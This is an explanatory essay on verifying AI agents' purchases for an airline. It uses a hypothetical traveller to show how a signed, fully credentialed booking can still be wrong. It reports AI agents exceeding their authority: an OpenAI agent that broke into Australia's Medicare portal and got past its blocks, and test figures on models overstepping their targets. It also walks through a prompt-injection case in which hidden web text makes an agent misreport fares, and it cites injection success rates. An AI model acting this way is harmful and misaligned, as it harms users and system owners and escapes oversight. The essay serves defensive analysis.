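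The airline has an easier problem because it can limit how much money it loses to a lie. Suppose a passenger writes that her father has died and asks the airline's model to waive a €40 change fee. The airline could allow the model to waive fees of up to €50, once per booking, and have the payment software enforce both limits. The model can then waive the fee without asking for a death certificate, and a caller who lied would gain €40. If she asks for a €600 refund for the same reason, the software blocks it and an employee asks to see a document.

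## What a fully verified request leaves unknown

Suppose that Northbridge's agent sends its message to the airline again, and this time every sentence checks out. The signature is valid, and the airline has confirmed that northbridge.example belongs to the firm. Maria signed the delegation with a key on her own phone, and her bank signed the €400 limit. A mandate with her signature contains the digest of the €385 booking. An attestation from the chip matches the published measurement of model M with its filters in place. The airline might now reason as follows:

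1. Every credential is genuine and current.
2. The booking is within the permission.
3. So Maria wants this booking.

The conclusion about what Maria wants doesn't follow from premises about what she signed. To reach it, the airline also has to assume that she understood what she signed, that she wants everything it allows, and that nobody else influenced the agent's choice.

### Four bookings that pass every check

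While comparing fares, the agent opens a travel site that earns a commission on tickets sold through its links. The page contains a line of white text on a white background saying that the cheaper flights have sold out and that AI agents should book the €385 fare through the site. The agent tells Maria that €385 is the lowest price, and she approves it, although the airline is still selling a seat for €240. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was reading as material for its task.

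A permission can also allow more than the user wants. Suppose Maria signed conditions in advance instead of confirming a booking. She asked for "Lisbon, up to €400" and didn't think to exclude overnight stops. The agent buys a €385 ticket with an eleven-hour overnight stop at Frankfurt airport. Gaps like this are hard to avoid because, as Zhou and Zhang explain, users typically state a goal and the agent chooses the steps as it gathers information. Maria had to set her conditions before she knew which flights were available.

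The agent may also misread the request. Maria types "Lisbon, 05/06", meaning 5 June. The agent reads this as 6 May, finds a flight and asks her to confirm. Her phone shows the date in the American style, as 05/06, so she sees what she typed and approves it with her fingerprint. The digest in the mandate matches the booking, but the booking is for the wrong month.

Finally, Maria herself may be acting in bad faith. She could approve the flight, take it, and then tell her bank that the agent bought the ticket without her permission. She did want the booking, so step 3 is true, but the airline was also counting on her to stand by the purchase. Prompt injection makes her story more believable because it can cause agents to buy things their users never wanted.

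### The confused deputy

The travel site's trick is an old one. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, on a system that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics on its own use and where the company also kept its billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

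A program is a confused deputy when one party gives it valid authority and another party tricks it into using that authority. The owner of the travel site can't spend Maria's money, but he can write text that her agent will read. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, a researcher at Ox Security makes the same point about current attacks: "The agent already has the permissions it needs." Ox examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. These included agent skills, which are packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. Of the skills Ox flagged as suspicious, 44% contained instructions to send data out.

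A check for stolen keys can't detect a confused deputy, because nobody has stolen a key. Northbridge's agent holds the private key, the nonce is fresh, and Northbridge has no theft to report. The planted text also leaves the attested measurement unchanged.

Hardy's remedy was to make the customer hand over the right to write to the output file along with the file's name. The compiler would then use the customer's right for the debugging output and its own right for the statistics. A customer who named the billing file would have no such right to hand over, so the write would fail.

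Northbridge can apply part of this by giving the agent a separate token for each job, so that a page it reads while working for Maria can't make it change another customer's booking. But this doesn't stop the travel site, because the site gets the agent to spend Maria's money on a Lisbon flight for Maria, which she gave the agent the right to do.

Another defence is to restrict where important values may come from. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source that may authorise one, and describe a system, ToolFence, that checks the origin of sensitive values before a tool runs. This works well for the payee, which needn't come from a web page, but badly for the fare, because Maria sent the agent to the web to find one.

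### How often planted instructions work

Testers measure prompt injection by hiding instructions in web pages, emails or tool results and counting how often the agent follows them. Anthropic publishes such figures for its models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's July results on a general benchmark that also covered competitors' models. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February results for an agent that operates a computer through its screen.

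| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
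| Muse Spark (Meta) | General benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | General benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |

The rate depends heavily on what the agent is doing. In a restricted coding environment, the same Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a rate of 7.03% per attempt in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards, and a headline rate of 31% in the browser before safeguards. Opus 5's rate was zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

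OpenAI's newer models have improved too. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports an October result from OpenAI with a failure rate of just under 3% for attacks in outside content. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rates.

These are mostly developers' tests of their own products, so a zero means that the chosen attacks failed. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that it successfully attacked frontier models from every provider. Anthropic wrote of an earlier model that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk and that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection". Attackers can also put the same text in front of many agents with no extra effort. If 10,000 agents each encountered one attack that worked 0.2% of the time, about 20 would follow it.

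Surviving a large number of test attacks is weak evidence that an agent is safe. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a study in which researchers retrained a small model on attacks found by two automated tools. New attacks later succeeded against the version trained on 7,132 successful attacks in as many as 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and against the version trained on 4,282 in at most 11. The larger collection apparently contained many rewordings of a few tricks. If Northbridge told the airline that its agent had survived thousands of attacks, the airline would need to know how many kinds of attack those included.

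The airline can't work out from any of these rates how many of the bookings it receives result from planted instructions. That depends on which pages the agents have read, and the airline doesn't see those.

### The agent on the Medicare portal

An agent can also do harm without an attacker, even when its operator is well known. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal.

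OpenAI later said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, "without a private account or password". The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and said its models "took actions we did not intend". According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocked the agent and the agent had found a way around the blocks.

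Unlike Maria's booking, this went beyond any permission the agent had. It also shows that an agent can act unsafely even when its operator is known. OpenAI is among the best-known operators, had no apparent wish to attack Medicare, and didn't know at the time that its agent had done so. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

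If the agent had signed its requests, the portal's logs would have linked them to OpenAI in June. Instead, Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of OpenAI's involvement from an email sent to an inbox for public tips on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Staff found the email the following afternoon. A signature would have let the agency contact OpenAI or block its key much earlier, but only if someone had noticed the intrusion. The government's systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

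The signature wouldn't have kept the agent out. The public reporting page didn't require a credential, and a valid signature doesn't make a request harmless. If the portal had inspected signed requests from familiar companies less closely, the signature might even have helped the agent get in. The signature also wouldn't have shown that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards.

One operator can run models that behave very differently. After a separate attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself, but if the results are roughly right, a site that checks only for OpenAI's signature can't distinguish a model that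 often oversteps from one that rarely does.

Attribution has so far had few consequences for OpenAI. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to disclose such incidents immediately. However, the recommendation only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

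### Judging the caller by its behaviour

If credentials can't establish what a caller intends, the airline can watch what it does. Cequence argues in *Everyone now says behavior matters. We’ve been analyzing it for a decade* that an actor's conduct matters more than what it claims to be. Its evidence includes a large consumer platform where it blocked 3.51 million login attempts in 31 days. Help Net Security reports that about 82% of them scored too low for ordinary bot detection to catch.

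Harrell (2026), in *When AI Agents Become Bots*, explains that the traffic behind this figure came from an open-source library that let AI assistants and home automation systems log in for legitimate users and fetch their data. The software sent usernames and passwords straight to the login address used by the platform's mobile app, without first opening a browser session as a person would. Its unusual handling of cookies, the small files by which a site recognises a returning browser, accounted for 3.09 million of the blocks. The library's users tried changing the browser name, moving to other servers and automating a real browser, but Harrell says none of this worked.

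Cequence therefore has good evidence that behaviour can reveal software that other tests miss. It has not shown that behaviour reveals bad intent, since the library was logging in for people who had chosen to use it. Harrell, Cequence's director of product marketing, argues that intent makes no difference to the security risk when unauthorised software logs in at this speed. Detecting the software may be enough for a platform that wants to keep all of it out, but the airline wants to admit agents and refuse only the bookings their users don't want.

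Behavioural checks also mistake some people for agents. Akamai found that its model tended to make this error with visitors who opened a page, clicked one link and left. A customer who already knows which flight she wants might browse this way.

An airline can learn little from the behaviour behind a single booking sent through an API. There are no mouse movements to examine, and a €385 ticket to Lisbon is an ordinary purchase. The airline has a better chance of spotting a manipulated agent if it compares many bookings. If agents from several operators all start buying expensive fares through the same travel site within an hour, somebody has probably planted instructions on that site.

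Northbridge can do more, because it has Maria's original request. PIPETTE, a system from the same study of retrained models, trains an agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their attacks over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The agents also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. In one comparison, PromptGuard, a filter that discards suspicious documents, blocked slightly more attacks, but the agent using it finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks because the filter had removed data it needed.

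A check of this kind can still repeat the agent's mistake. If the model read "05/06" as 6 May, it will probably conclude that Maria wanted a flight on 6 May. The airline also has to trust Northbridge's claim that the check ran, unless the attestation covers it.

### Limiting and reversing the damage

A spending cap limits losses without the airline having to work out why a booking is wrong. OpenAI compares its safeguards to the limits on a support worker who can issue refunds only up to a set amount, according to Blockchain News. With a €400 limit on total spending, Maria can lose no more than €400, whether the cause is the travel site, the overnight stop or the misread date.

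If she can also cancel, she may lose nothing. The airline could hold the seat for 24 hours before taking payment, which would give her time to notice the wrong month. But it couldn't sell the seat to anyone else during that time, and a trader could send a thousand agents to reserve seats that nobody intends to buy. The airline might reasonably offer the delay for a flight three months away and charge a deposit for one that leaves tomorrow.

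Some payment systems can't reverse a payment once it is final. In their survey of agent commerce, Mao and colleagues describe one solution, escrow, where a third party holds the money until the buyer receives what it paid for. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, other agents judge whether the goods meet the agreed terms. This protects the buyer only if those agents judge correctly, and an attacker who compromises one could have the money released even though the buyer received nothing.

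Neither a cap nor a refund helps when the harm isn't financial. If planted text causes the agent to send Maria's passport number to a stranger, she can't take it back. OpenAI's Safe Url feature detects when an agent is about to send conversation data to an outside address, shows the user what would be sent, and blocks the transfer unless she agrees.

### Asking Maria through another channel

The airline can also ask Maria directly, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent to pass on the question or the answer. With Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, the airline would ask her login provider to send a prompt to her phone.

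The channel has to be one the agent can't access. A code sent by email is useless if the agent reads Maria's inbox. The airline also has to use contact details it held before the agent had access to her account. Otherwise, a hijacked agent might change the phone number and approve its own purchase. Compare the Cloud's *Cequence Launches Behavioural Bot Detection and Biometric Verification Built for Agentic AI* describes a product in which the user gives a fingerprint or face scan and her own device signs the result. For risky actions by agents, such as a bank transfer, the product prompts her at the time of the action instead of at login.

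Checking an agent's authorisation when it attempts a specific action seems to be uncommon. In a survey published by Cequence, only 34% of organisations said they do this, and most relied on standing permissions or periodic reviews.

The content of the prompt determines which mistakes Maria can catch. A prompt that reads "Approve €385 to Example Airline?" would reveal none of the problems. If the airline includes "6 May" and "overnight stop in Frankfurt, 11 hours", she will probably notice both. To expose the travel site's trick, the airline would have to tell her about its €240 seat, and it earns more by not telling her. If she is acting in bad faith, she will approve, but her answer will make it harder for her to deny the purchase later.

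Otsuka and colleagues argue that CIBA cannot keep up with the number of actions that autonomous agents take. Frequent prompts also tire people into approving whatever appears. Cequence advises saving extra checks for payments, new payees and changes to who controls an account, according to Help Net Security. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits in October, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products, so a site that followed this advice would not apply extra checks to most agent visits.

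### Records for a later dispute

When Maria tells her bank that she never wanted the ticket, the airline needs evidence that can still be checked months later. It should keep the signed request, the tokens and the mandate. It should also keep the public keys and the results of the revocation checks it relied on, because certificates expire and operators replace their keys. A copy of the confirmation prompt would show what the airline told her.

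These records help against a customer who denies everything, but they don't settle a dispute with one who admits signing and says the agent misled her. The evidence for her claim is the travel site's hidden text and the agent's message about the lowest fare, and both are in Northbridge's logs. Northbridge may not want to produce a log showing that a web page tricked its agent.

The airline could ask Northbridge to include a digest of the agent's log in each booking request. The airline could then detect later edits to the log, but not anything left out from the start. The log might also contain private conversations that Maria doesn't want an airline or a bank to read.

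Tools for handling disputes are at an early stage. Mao and colleagues describe signed agreements that record the terms of a deal and signed receipts that prove a payment went through, but neither shows what the buyer meant to buy. They also found that OKX, a company promoting its own agent payment protocol, had inconsistencies between its launch material and its technical documentation in how it described escrow and dispute handling. If a customer's contract makes her responsible for her agent's acts, she may not get her money back even with a record of how a web page deceived the agent.

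### Could better credentials close the gap?

One view is that the airline accepted poor credentials and that better ones would remove most of the problem. Zhou and Zhang don't claim this, but their survey describes several components of better credentials. Some systems derive a narrow permission from the task, or use a user's earlier choices to predict what she would allow. Such a system might have excluded the night in Frankfurt. Another system, SUDP, ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only that operation. If the description had shown the month as a word, Maria would probably have noticed the wrong date.

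Otsuka and colleagues take the opposing view, arguing that current credentials cover only an agent's container. They list verifying an agent's intent among five structural gaps that they say more engineering alone will not close.

No credential can show what an agent will do next, but the airline doesn't always need to predict that, because it can refuse any request outside the agent's permission. If Maria's mandate specifies the flight, date and price, the agent can make only one booking, so its intent hardly matters. If the mandate specifies only "Lisbon, up to €400", the agent may have hundreds of flights to choose from, and the airline can't tell whether the agent chose one for Maria's benefit or for the travel site's.

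Since a narrower permission leaves more of the choices to Maria, better credentials will probably help most with purchases that a few fields can describe, such as a single flight. They will help much less if she asks the agent to plan a week in Lisbon, because she can't list in advance everything she would dislike. The airline also can't tell from them whether she plans to dispute the bill. It has the same problem with customers who book for themselves. It can use its records to challenge the dispute, and it can refuse to sell to her again.
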